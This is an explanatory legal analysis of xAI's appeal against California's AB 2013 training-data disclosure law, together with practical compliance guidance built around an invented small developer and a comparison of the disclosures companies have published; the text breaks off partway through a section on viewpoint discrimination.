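# xAI's Ninth Circuit appeal over California's training-data law and what it means for state AI transparency mandates

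## The law, the lawsuit and where the appeal stands

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers who make a generative AI system available to Californians to post on their website a "high-level summary" of the data they trained it on, covering twelve topics listed in the statute. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 as sections 3110 and 3111 of the state's Civil Code. xAI, Elon Musk's company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, had sued to stop it three days earlier. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the lawsuit runs, and xAI appealed that refusal to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and eight other western states. xAI now belongs to Musk's SpaceX, and some reports call it SpaceXAI, but it is still named X.AI LLC in the court papers.

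Other states are watching because they have passed similar laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names three laws that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger: California's SB 53, which makes developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, New York's similar RAISE Act, and Illinois' SB 315. Congress has an interest too, since a bipartisan House bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set national training-data disclosure rules, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, thinks the case could invalidate or at least "defang" transparency laws of all kinds. Much depends on the judges' reasoning as well as on who wins, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, told the court in its brief.

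### The course of the case

The main dates come from xAI's court filings and two running accounts of the case: *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) by the newsletter Popular AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor signs AB 2013 |
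| 29 December 2025 | xAI sues the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the federal district court for the Central District of California (No. 2:25-cv-12295) |
| 1 January 2026 | AB 2013 takes effect |
| 16 January 2026 | xAI asks for a preliminary injunction |
| 23 February 2026 | Hearing date before District Judge Jesus Bernal |
| 4 March 2026 | Judge Bernal denies the injunction |
| 17 March 2026 | xAI appeals to the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-1591) |
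| Mid-May 2026 | xAI files its opening brief |
| 15 July 2026 | California files its response |
| 22 July 2026 | Outside groups file briefs supporting California |
| 4 September 2026 | xAI files its reply |
| 18 November 2026 | The Ninth Circuit hears oral argument in Pasadena |

Published accounts disagree on the date of the denial and the district where xAI sued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) describes the denial as a Thursday order, which would make the date 5 March. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported it on the afternoon of 4 March, California time, so the earlier date is right. Sokhansanj and Arnold place the lawsuit in the Northern District, but xAI's own motion is captioned for the Central District.

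The briefs filed on 22 July are amicus briefs, which are arguments from people or groups who are not parties to the case. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed jointly with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually litigates for speakers against the government, also filed in support of California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes its position that a law that helps accurate information about commercial products reach the public should face only relaxed First Amendment review.

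The Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November 2026, according to Popular AI. At oral argument ten days earlier, Judge Danielle Forrest pressed California's lawyers on where the state's power to demand information would end. Predictions made before the argument favored California, but they came from the law's supporters. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that joined the coalition's brief, told Transformer in July that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

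Judge Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court until the appeal is over, but the law remains in effect. Developers must still publish summaries of their training data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so.

### What a preliminary injunction is, and what the appeal can decide

A constitutional lawsuit can take years to reach a final judgment. A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops the government from enforcing a law in the meantime, before anyone has proved anything at trial. Since such an order suspends what an elected legislature has enacted, the party asking for it has to meet four conditions. The motion itself, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), lists them:

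- the challenger has a substantial likelihood of winning the case;
- without the order, it faces harm that no later judgment could repair;
- that harm outweighs the harm to the state from suspending the law;
- the order serves the public interest.

Disclosing a trade secret can cause irreparable harm, because no court can undo what competitors have learned. But xAI also had to show that it was likely to win, and Judge Bernal found that it had not done so for any of its claims. Bloomberg Law quotes him objecting to the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. He also wrote, as MLex reported, that xAI had "demonstrated a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which falls short of the likelihood required for an injunction. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* goes too far in calling the order the first federal ruling "upholding" a state AI transparency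 law, because the judge left the law in force without finding it constitutional.

The Ninth Circuit is reviewing only Judge Bernal's refusal of the injunction, based on the papers he had in front of him. Appeals judges in this position decide questions of law afresh, including which First Amendment test applies, but they mostly defer to the trial judge on findings of fact and the balancing of harms. They hear no witnesses, and the written record is thin because the case was barely two months old when Bernal ruled.

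Part of the dispute is which side the missing evidence should count against. Judge Bernal thought it too early to say whether AB 2013 demands more disclosure than its purpose requires. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports xAI's argument that the judge accepted that "consumer curiosity", the only interest California had put forward, was not enough to justify the law, but still ruled against xAI by speculating about what the state might someday demonstrate. The gaps count against California if it had to justify its law at the injunction stage, and against xAI if the company had to show that the law would probably fall.

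Neither result would end the lawsuit. If the panel affirms, the case goes back to Judge Bernal, where xAI can gather evidence and still try to win. A reversal could free xAI from enforcement for now, but California could still defend the law at trial and win. If the panel publishes its reading of the First Amendment, that reading would outlast the temporary order.

### xAI's claims, and what "as applied" means

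xAI makes three claims. Under the First Amendment, it argues that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds its models. Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, it argues that publication would destroy its trade secrets and that the state offers nothing in return. Under the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, it argues that the law is too vague to follow, since the statute never defines "dataset" or explains how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be. Transformer reports that a win on takings or vagueness could bring down AB 2013 but would probably pose less of a threat to other AI transparency laws. The speech claim is the one that could spread.

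A facial challenge argues that a law is unconstitutional in general, while an as-applied challenge argues only that it is unconstitutional for the challenger. Suppose a bakery objects to a rule requiring an ingredient label on every loaf. In a facial challenge, it would argue that the rule is unconstitutional for all bakeries. In an as-applied challenge, it might argue that the rule is unconstitutional in its own case because its sourdough depends on a secret ingredient, which would leave open whether other bakeries have to comply. xAI brings its speech and takings claims only as applied to itself, but its vagueness claim is both facial and as-applied.

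The narrower, as-applied route makes sense because the Supreme Court made facial challenges under the First Amendment hard to win in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Signals Mixed Bag for Litigants in NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) describes Ninth Circuit judges taking that ruling seriously within weeks, in arguments over two other California technology laws. But a company that says a law is unconstitutional as applied to it needs facts about itself, so Judge Bernal's remark about generalizations and hypotheticals is a problem for xAI here. A win would also be narrower. If the court accepted only the as-applied claims, California could not enforce the law against xAI in this way, but another developer would have to make its own case, though it could rely on the panel's reasoning.

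xAI has already posted a summary, dated 30 December 2025, which it describes as a limited disclosure made "as a precaution" that reveals no trade secrets. The company says it fears California will call this summary insufficient and demand more. The practical dispute is therefore over how much detail the state can demand, and no public ruling has yet established how much AB 2013 requires.

### Compelled speech and the three First Amendment tests

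The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The best-known example of such compelled speech is a public school ordering its pupils to salute the flag, which the Supreme Court forbade in 1943. Companies have this protection too, so a law that makes a business publish something about its product regulates the business's speech. Many such laws are still valid, usually because they concern commercial speech.

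Commercial speech is speech tied to a product or a transaction, and the First Amendment protects it less strongly. The core case is an advertisement, which does little more than propose a sale. The category's reach beyond advertising is less settled. The brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology relies on Ninth Circuit decisions that also include speech communicating the terms of an "actual or potential" transaction, even when nothing is being advertised.

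Courts judge compelled speech by one of three tests. Two are named after Supreme Court cases about advertising by an electric utility (*Central Hudson*, 1980) and by a lawyer (*Zauderer*, 1985).

| Test | Where it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of speech, unless the speech is commercial | It serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |
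| *Central Hudson* test (intermediate scrutiny) | Commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* test | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | It reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

The bakery example shows why the choice of test matters. Under *Zauderer*, the state could easily defend a rule requiring a plain list of ingredients. "Flour, water, salt, yeast" is factual, undisputed, useful to shoppers with allergies, and short enough to fit on one line of the label. The test is harder for the state to meet if the label must carry a contested message. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in baked and fried foods, because scientists disagree about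 the risk.

Under *Central Hudson*, the judge looks more closely at how well the rule fits its purpose. The judge would probably uphold a requirement simply to list the ingredients. If the state also requires the weight of each ingredient and the name of the flour mill, the bakery can argue that a shopper with an allergy needs neither, and it may well win on those items.

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, and even the plain list might not. A general wish to inform shoppers is unlikely to count as a compelling interest. Preventing deaths from allergic reactions might, but the bakery will then argue that a warning limited to common allergens would prevent them while forcing it to say less.

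Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label", a partisan comparison. xAI describes the summary the law requires as a "roadmap" for competitors, which sounds more like a recipe. Which description is more accurate depends partly on how detailed the summary must be, which the parties dispute.

The test a court applies depends on whether the disclosure is commercial speech and, if it is, which of two easier tests governs, *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer*. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to address the public directly rather than report to the government, and that recent Ninth Circuit precedent generally applies strict scrutiny to such duties unless the speech is commercial. He found that it probably was and applied *Central Hudson*.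 xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants *Zauderer*. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes California's brief, in which the state calls the summaries "classic commercial speech".

The choice of test may not settle the appeal, because xAI also argues that AB 2013 fails whichever one applies. If the panel affirms on Judge Bernal's reasoning, California would keep its law, but companies that challenge other disclosure laws could ask for *Central Hudson* review, which is harder for a state to satisfy than *Zauderer*.

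## What a developer must publish while the appeal is pending

AB 2013 is still in force for every developer it covers, including xAI. The law firm Jones Walker warns companies in *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) that the litigation may run for years but the duty to publish applies now. Waiting for the Ninth Circuit is also risky because a win for xAI might protect only xAI.

AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) archives the full text of the statute, which is short enough to work through in order. The example here is Harbor Letters, an invented company with six employees that runs a free website to help California tenants write to their landlords. It started from an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and alter, and trained it further on tenants' letters, a process called fine-tuning. It launched in August 2026 and plans to release a new version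 in January 2027, also trained on conversations with its users.

### Whether the law applies

Section 3110 defines a developer as a person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system or service for use by the public. A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, and the definition expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. So Harbor Letters is very likely a developer, even though another company built the original model. Its small size and use of an open-weight model don't exempt it, because, as Popular AI points out, the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight releases.

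As enacted, AB 2013 covers anyone who substantially modifies an AI system, as well as its original developer. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that late amendments restricted the duty to the original developer, which doesn't match the enacted text. In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, the law firm Goodwin (2026) also reads the law as extending to those who modify a system, and it advises companies that materially modify other developers' models to check whether they are covered.

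The law is less clear for a company that writes instructions for a model and builds a website around it but never changes the model itself. Such a company arguably "designs" an AI service, but it has no training data in the ordinary sense. Section 3110, however, defines training to include testing and validating, so if the company tried out its service on a set of sample letters, those letters may count. Judge Bernal declined to decide whether developers must make disclosures for systems they license or incorporate from others, because xAI had not alleged that it has any. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints that part of his order. A short summary that names the model and describes the test data would take little effort and could protect the company if the law does apply to it.

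The remaining conditions concern the system:

- It must be generative, meaning that it produces content such as text, images, video or audio. A program that only sorts spam is outside the law.
- The developer must make it publicly available to Californians, free or for payment. The definition of the public leaves out a company's corporate affiliates and a hospital's medical staff, so a hospital that builds a note-writing tool for its own doctors owes no summary. The statute doesn't address products sold only to other businesses.
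- Its release, or the release of a substantial modification to it, must date from 1 January 2022 or later. An older system comes within the law once its developer substantially updates it.

The law has three narrow exemptions. The first covers systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, for example by detecting intrusions or fraud. The second covers systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace. The third covers systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity. A general chatbot that also detects phishing emails doesn't qualify, because security isn't its sole purpose. A defense product loses its exemption if the developer also sells it to a state police force.

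### When to post and when to update

The first deadline was 1 January 2026. Since then, a developer has had to post its documentation before it makes a new system or a substantial modification available to Californians. If Harbor Letters releases its new version on a Monday and posts the summary on Friday, it has broken the law for four days. The summary has to be on the developer's own website, so a page on a model-sharing site is not enough.

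The statute requires no annual review. A developer must update its summary for a new release only if the release materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, and the statute sets no numerical threshold for "materially". Harbor Letters would need to update its summary if it fine-tuned the model to write in Spanish, but not if it redesigned its home page. Monthly retraining on new conversations is a less clear case. A workable rule is to update whenever retraining noticeably changes the company's own test scores or the company would announce the change to its users.

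The summary Harbor Letters posted in August would have been accurate then, but it would be out of date for the new version due in January. It would not mention users' conversations, and at a minimum its answers on sources, dataset size, personal information and dates would be wrong.

Before the law took effect, the law firm Perkins Coie warned that developers with older systems may have to reconstruct missing records for their first summary, because the training sets for many models grew over years. Developers can avoid this problem in future releases by logging each dataset when they first use it.

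### The twelve items

The table lists the twelve items in statutory order, with answers Harbor Letters might draft for its new version. Its datasets are 42,000 letters from two charities, 15,000 synthetic letters it generated with another model, 6,000 conversations with users, and 1,000 letters its staff wrote as a test set.

| Item | What the summary must give | Harbor Letters' draft answer |
|---|---|---|
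| 1 | The sources or owners of the datasets | Two tenant advice charities in California, users who opted in, our own staff, and synthetic letters that we generated |
| 2 | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | They teach the model how tenants describe problems and what a clear complaint looks like. We use the staff letters to test it |
| 3 | The number of data points; general ranges are allowed, and estimates for datasets that keep changing | 50,000 to 100,000 letters and conversations. This includes an estimated 6,000 conversations, a number that is growing |
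| 4 | The types of data points: the labels used or, for unlabeled data, general characteristics | Text. The charity letters carry labels for the type of complaint: repairs, deposits, rent or eviction. The rest are unlabeled letters and chat messages |
| 5 | Whether the datasets include data protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain | They include letters protected by copyright and are not entirely in the public domain |
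| 6 | Whether the developer purchased or licensed the datasets | We licensed the charity letters. We purchased no data |
| 7 | Whether the datasets include personal information | Yes. We removed names and addresses from the charity letters, but some conversations contain personal information |
| 8 | Whether the datasets include aggregate consumer information | No |
| 9 | Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose | Yes. We removed names and addresses to protect privacy, and duplicates to improve the model's writing |
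| 10 | The period in which the data were collected, with a notice if collection is ongoing | The charities collected their letters from 2015 to 2025. We produced the staff and synthetic letters in May and June 2026. We have collected conversations since August 2026 and still do |
| 11 | The dates the datasets were first used in development | June 2026 for all the letters, October 2026 for the conversations |
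| 12 | Whether development used, or continuously uses, synthetic data generation; the developer may add why | Yes. We generate letters about rare complaints that the charity letters seldom cover |

Items 5 to 9 and item 12 all begin with "whether", so the natural answer to each is yes or no, with an explanation if it helps. "May include" is a weak answer when the developer could check.

Items 7 and 8 use definitions from California's consumer privacy law. Personal information means information that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or household, but it excludes much that is lawfully public, so a developer that trains on web pages should check the definition before answering. Aggregate consumer information describes a group with individual identities removed, such as the share of tenants in Fresno who complained about mold.

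Items 10 and 11 are easy to confuse. Item 10 covers when the data was gathered, and item 11 covers when the developer started using it. The earliest charity letters were gathered more than a decade before the developer started using them.

The list of twelve items is a minimum. *Civil Code section 3111*, as published by Public.Law, twice introduces its requirements with "including, but not limited to", without specifying what else a developer might have to add. Answering all twelve items completely is the best protection available, but it doesn't guarantee that the state will be satisfied.

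### How much detail to give

The law doesn't define "high-level", but the bill's history partly clarifies the term. According to Shen and colleagues, industry groups objected that the bill was vague and protected trade secrets poorly, and committee amendments then reduced the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". The Senate version also allowed general ranges for the number of data points. These changes suggest that legislators did not expect an inventory of individual works. Popular AI also notes that the text doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

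The bill's purpose, however, favors a more specific summary. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis that the bill would let Californians make "informed decisions about the AI systems they purchase and engage with". A summary that would be equally true of every chatbot on the market would do little to help them do that. Harbor Letters' answer to item 1 describes its suppliers without naming them, which is probably enough for a high-level summary. Naming the two charities would be safer, if Harbor Letters' contracts allow it.

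The statute leaves "data point" undefined as well. For a language model, it could be a document or a token (a word or piece of a word). Harbor Letters counts letters and conversations. Counting either documents or tokens seems defensible if the summary states the unit, but a number without a unit doesn't tell the reader much. The statute also doesn't limit how wide a range can be.

Some developers have posted one summary for the whole company. Separate summaries for each system fit the statute better, because it ties the documentation to "the generative artificial intelligence system or service" and each substantial modification creates a new duty. A company-wide summary is easier to maintain, but it can't easily give the right dates and data sizes for several models. One page with a shared introduction and a dated entry for each model would avoid most of the repetition.

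#### Models built on other models

Harbor Letters doesn't know what the original developer trained the base model on, and the statute is unclear about whether it has to find out. Section 3111 opens by referring to data "used by the developer to train" the system, which for Harbor Letters would mean only the data it used itself. But the summary must cover datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include the base model's data. xAI complained about this difference between "training" and "development", and Judge Bernal left the question to be decided on a fuller record.

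A practical answer is to describe one's own datasets fully, name the base model, its version and its developer, and link to that developer's summary if there is one. The link shows readers which claims Harbor Letters can vouch for. A law firm's template on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, takes this approach, with fields for whether the release is a substantial modification and for the underlying model and its developer.

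#### Confidential details

AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, so a developer can't leave an item blank because the answer is valuable. It can control only how specific the answer is. SB 53, by contrast, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

Rivals would learn most from the name of an important dataset. xAI predicts in its complaint that OpenAI would almost certainly acquire such a dataset if it learned that xAI was using one, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. A developer worried about this can group datasets by kind, give each group's size as a range, and explain why it filters data without giving the filter settings. It should also read its supplier contracts before publishing, since some may forbid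 naming the supplier.

Harbor Letters should keep a private record that matches every answer on the public page to actual datasets and names the person who checked it. If the state later asks why the summary gives a range of 50,000 to 100,000, Harbor Letters can show its count.

Jones Walker notes that the answers to items 5 and 6, on copyrighted and licensed material, could give copyright plaintiffs information they have been fighting to obtain in court. Developers still have to give these answers, but they have reason to have a lawyer read them first.

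### What the large developers have posted

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had documentation on their websites by 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*. OpenAI's is a few paragraphs of prose, published as OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. Anthropic's is longer and follows a numbered format. The table compares their main answers, using the passages of Anthropic's document that appear in Goodwin's analysis and in a critique by Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*

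| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources (1) | Public data, data from partners, users, human trainers and researchers | Public web pages gathered by a crawler, third parties, labeling services, users who opted in, data generated internally |
| Size (3) | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Types (4) | Text, images, audio, audiovisual content | Text, images, human preference data, safety and adversarial data |
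| Intellectual property (5) | Some data may be under copyright, some is in the public domain | May include material under third-party rights, some is in the public domain |
| Purchased or licensed (6) | Data from partners, with no mention of purchase or license | Data from third parties under commercial arrangements |
| Personal information (7) | May be included; OpenAI takes steps to reduce it | "Incidentally" present in internet data |
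| Aggregate consumer information (8) | May be included | May be included, to the extent that it is in the web pages or acquired datasets |
| Processing (9) | Various techniques to improve performance and accuracy | Tools to obscure sensitive data, where appropriate |
| Collection period (10) | From about 2018, ongoing | Varies by model, with a reference to each model's own documentation |
| First use (11) | 2021 | No date |
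| Synthetic data (12) | Yes | Yes |

Goodwin says that neither company identifies a specific dataset and that OpenAI's text touches on all twelve items. The second point is generous on item 6, since OpenAI's phrase "data that we partner with third parties to access" doesn't show whether the company bought the data, licensed it or got it some other way. OpenAI's two dates are also hard to use because it gives a single starting year for collection and a single one for first use, covering every system it offers, including models released years apart.

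Anthropic's document is more detailed, as both Johnston and Shen and colleagues acknowledge, but it has clearer gaps. For the collection period, it refers readers to the "system card", the technical report that accompanies each model. Johnston found no collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's newest model. Johnston also found no date of first use in either document, although item 11 requires one. Cross-references are a reasonable way to keep a summary short, but someone has to check that the other document contains the information.

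Johnston also argues that "billions of tokens" understates the size of the data by a factor of at least ten thousand, and compares it with Llama 3, a 2024 model that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. This inference relies on another company's model, but it is strong because leading models of that generation needed far more than a few billion tokens. The statute lets developers use general ranges, but a range should still include the true number.

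On aggregate consumer information, Anthropic answers that its datasets may contain it "to the extent" that the underlying sources do. That is true of any dataset, so readers still can't tell whether the information is there. Johnston also names sources that may be missing. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, but the sources listed in the summary don't obviously include scanned books. The omission would be proper only if Anthropic got the scans from an outside supplier or never trained a covered model on them.

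Johnston also concludes from an AI-text detector that Claude wrote the whole document. AB 2013 doesn't prohibit that, but a language model can turn the statute's list into plausible general answers without anyone looking at the company's data.

Like OpenAI, Google uses one brief statement, which covers products from Search and YouTube to Gemini. Shen and colleagues quote its acknowledgment that some datasets include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". This is firmer than "may include", but the "and/or" combines two items that the statute lists separately, so a reader still can't tell which of them the datasets include.

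#### Which xAI document is which

xAI's AB 2013 summary is the limited disclosure of 30 December 2025, though several other xAI documents are easy to mistake for it. Johnston reproduces a version of the summary and finds it about as vague as OpenAI's. Popular AI describes an xAI "California disclosure" that names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, but links to a file named as the company's frontier AI framework, the kind of safety document SB 53 requires. AI CERTs, a training and certification vendor, wrongly reports that xAI sued instead of disclosing anything.

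xAI has also published training-data summaries under European Union law, among them xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). That model reached the EU market on 14 July 2026, and a fine-tuned successor, Grok 4.6, followed on 12 August. If xAI offered them to Californians too, a summary from December 2025 would be out of date for both unless the company has revised it.

It is less certain whether Meta posted a summary by the deadline. AI CERTs lists it among the companies that did, but the same list contains the error about xAI. Goodwin, writing on 16 January, knew only of OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries, though it had missed Google's.

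Smaller companies use formats that a firm like Harbor Letters could copy. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has numbered headings that at first follow the order of the statute, which makes an omission easy to spot. It mentions synthetic "distilled" data, meaning training material produced by another model. *AI Models and Training Data*, from the writing tool QuillBot, is set out as questions and answers, which is easier to use for a customer with a single question.

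### What researchers have found

The paper by Shen and colleagues at Stanford is the fullest academic treatment of AB 2013 so far. It is a policy analysis with a short case study of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic summaries, and it has no scores or statistics. The researchers distinguish documentation, such as descriptions of sources and processing, from access to the data itself. Developers can give access through a lookup tool that tells people whether a given document is in the training set, or by releasing a sample of the data or all of it. The researchers then consider which level of disclosure each goal of transparency requires.

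AB 2013 requires only the first level of disclosure, a high-level summary. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings would need at least the lookup tool. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three companies' summaries is specific enough to guarantee the protection of personal data or copyright. This would still be true if the companies improved their answers considerably, because a high-level summary does not identify individual works.

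Their point about verification matters more for compliance. A summary is extremely difficult to check by examining the finished model. A model can have learned from a book without reproducing any of it on request, and the same passage may appear in several sources. Questioning a chatbot will not reveal whether its developer licensed a dataset. Testing a summary will usually require internal records or an informant, such as a data supplier who knows that the summary is false.

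The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford researchers, rated 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects on which the companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The index had changed its indicators and its list of companies, so not all of the fall reflects growing secrecy. The ratings came out before AB 2013 took effect, so they can serve only as a baseline for judging the law's results.

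A closer comparison is the EU's AI Act. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, for which there is a standard template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (March 2026) found that only a handful of providers had published one. Three of these were small organizations that emphasized data transparency, and the major providers had not yet published theirs. The study cited the good examples as evidence that high-quality summaries are feasible.

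Some of the largest developers have since published training-data summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and later releases in its lifecycle, whereas the company's California text covers everything it offers. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text data, including scientific text, legal documents, source code and posts from X. It also identifies Grok 4.5 as the model on which Grok 4.6 depends. Both companies can evidently produce summaries for particular models when a law clearly requires it.

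A template doesn't guarantee complete answers. Maynard, a blogger who compares the European summaries, found that Google had answered only three of the six questions about sources, and that Microsoft had written prose in some yes-or-no fields. But a blank field on a standard form is easier to spot than an item missing from a few paragraphs of prose. A developer that has completed the European form can reuse much of the material for California, so long as it checks the result against the twelve items and posts it on its own site.

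### Enforcement and penalties

AB 2013 sets no penalty and doesn't name an enforcer. Perkins Coie and Popular AI both report that the Assembly committee, in its analysis of the bill, expected it to be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law. That law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state can treat a breach of another statute, such as AB 2013, as an unlawful practice. A deliberately false summary could also count as fraudulent, so inventing an answer may be riskier than giving a vague one.

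The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can ask a court to order compliance and to impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, under section 17206 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Private individuals can sue only if they have lost money or property, and they can't collect the penalty.

The maximum depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which AB 2013 does not define. For example, Harbor Letters could release its new version without a summary and post one 40 days later, after 3,000 Californians have used the service.

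| If a violation is | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each release without a summary | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each day without a summary | 40 | $100,000 |
| Each Californian user | 3,000 | $7,500,000 |

The last figure is a theoretical maximum. In setting the amount, a court considers how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was willful, and what the defendant can afford. A six-person company that posted late by mistake would probably not pay anything close to the maximum. But for a developer with millions of users, how the court counts violations could matter more than anything else in the case.

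The state has taken some steps toward enforcement. Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department, headed by Attorney General Bonta, requested money from the Unfair Competition Law fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement. Jones Walker reports that Bonta has also launched an AI accountability program to strengthen his office's oversight. But Sokhansanj wrote in January that Bonta had issued no guidance and brought no enforcement action, and at the end of November Popular AI still described an action over a missing or inadequate summary only as a possibility.

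Bonta may have a tactical reason to wait. California is telling the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions. If he demanded much more detail than OpenAI has given, he would support xAI's claim that the law reaches its trade secrets. Accepting summaries like OpenAI's would weaken that claim, as Sokhansanj notes, and would give other developers a clearer idea of how little they can safely publish.

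## Which free-speech test applies to AB 2013

The Ninth Circuit first has to decide whether a training-data summary is commercial speech, because AB 2013 will probably fail if strict scrutiny applies. The choice between *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* matters only if the summary is commercial speech.

### Is the summary commercial speech?

xAI defines commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. An advertisement for a Grok subscription fits that definition. A web page about Grok's training data doesn't, because it makes no offer to anyone. The fullest statement of this view is xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Supreme Court in support of a drug industry group. The group wants the Court to review the Oregon drug-price case, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a law that makes drugmakers explain their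 prices. States may regulate advertising closely, xAI argues, because they have traditionally regulated the sales that it proposes. When a company is saying nothing to customers, a law that makes it speak is "just compelling speech".

California answers that AB 2013 gives people facts they can use to choose between AI models, according to MLex. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology accuses xAI of trimming the Supreme Court sentence it relies on. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Court wrote that commercial speech is "usually defined" narrowly, which allows for other kinds.

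The Ninth Circuit has gone beyond the narrow definition of commercial speech, and a three-judge panel must follow the court's earlier published decisions unless the Supreme Court or a larger Ninth Circuit panel has displaced them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court included speech that communicates the "terms" of an actual or potential transaction. In the Oregon drug-price case, it also included "information about" such transactions, and Judge Bernal relied on that broader wording. The summaries AB 2013 requires count as commercial speech only under that broader wording, because a training-data summary doesn't set out the terms for using Grok, as a price list would, but contains information that may affect someone's decision to use it.

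xAI objects that the broader wording has no stopping point, since almost any fact about a company could sway some customer. Its Supreme Court brief imagines shoppers who want to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs, or whether a carmaker thinks a rival's SUV is better than its own. California could distinguish some of these examples. The bankers' hours aren't a fact about a product, and the carmaker would have to give an opinion. But xAI also mentions whether Whole Foods sources its groceries sustainably. A state could easily turn that into factual questions about a product, and California's theory would seem to allow them.

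The company also says that the summary can't be commercial speech because it has no economic motive to publish it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that the same is true of many disclosures that courts accept. A drugmaker, for example, has no commercial reason to publicize its product's dangerous interactions with other drugs. The group adds that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets at the February hearing. xAI's Supreme Court brief makes similar comparisons, to "secret sauce" and Coca-Cola's formula. These comparisons help California show that the summary concerns a product, but they also help xAI, because a food label lists the ingredients without giving the formula.

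xAI's best Supreme Court precedent on factual disclosures is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. That figure was factual and useful to donors, yet the Court applied strict scrutiny. Its main reason was that fundraisers would have to recite the figure in the middle of an appeal for charity, which is fully protected speech. AB 2013 requires a separate web page and doesn't interrupt anything xAI wants to say, so the comparison is weaker than it first appears.

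### Whether the law takes sides

xAI also argues that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint. This gives the company a second route to stricter review, because a court that found viewpoint discrimination might apply it even to commercial speech.

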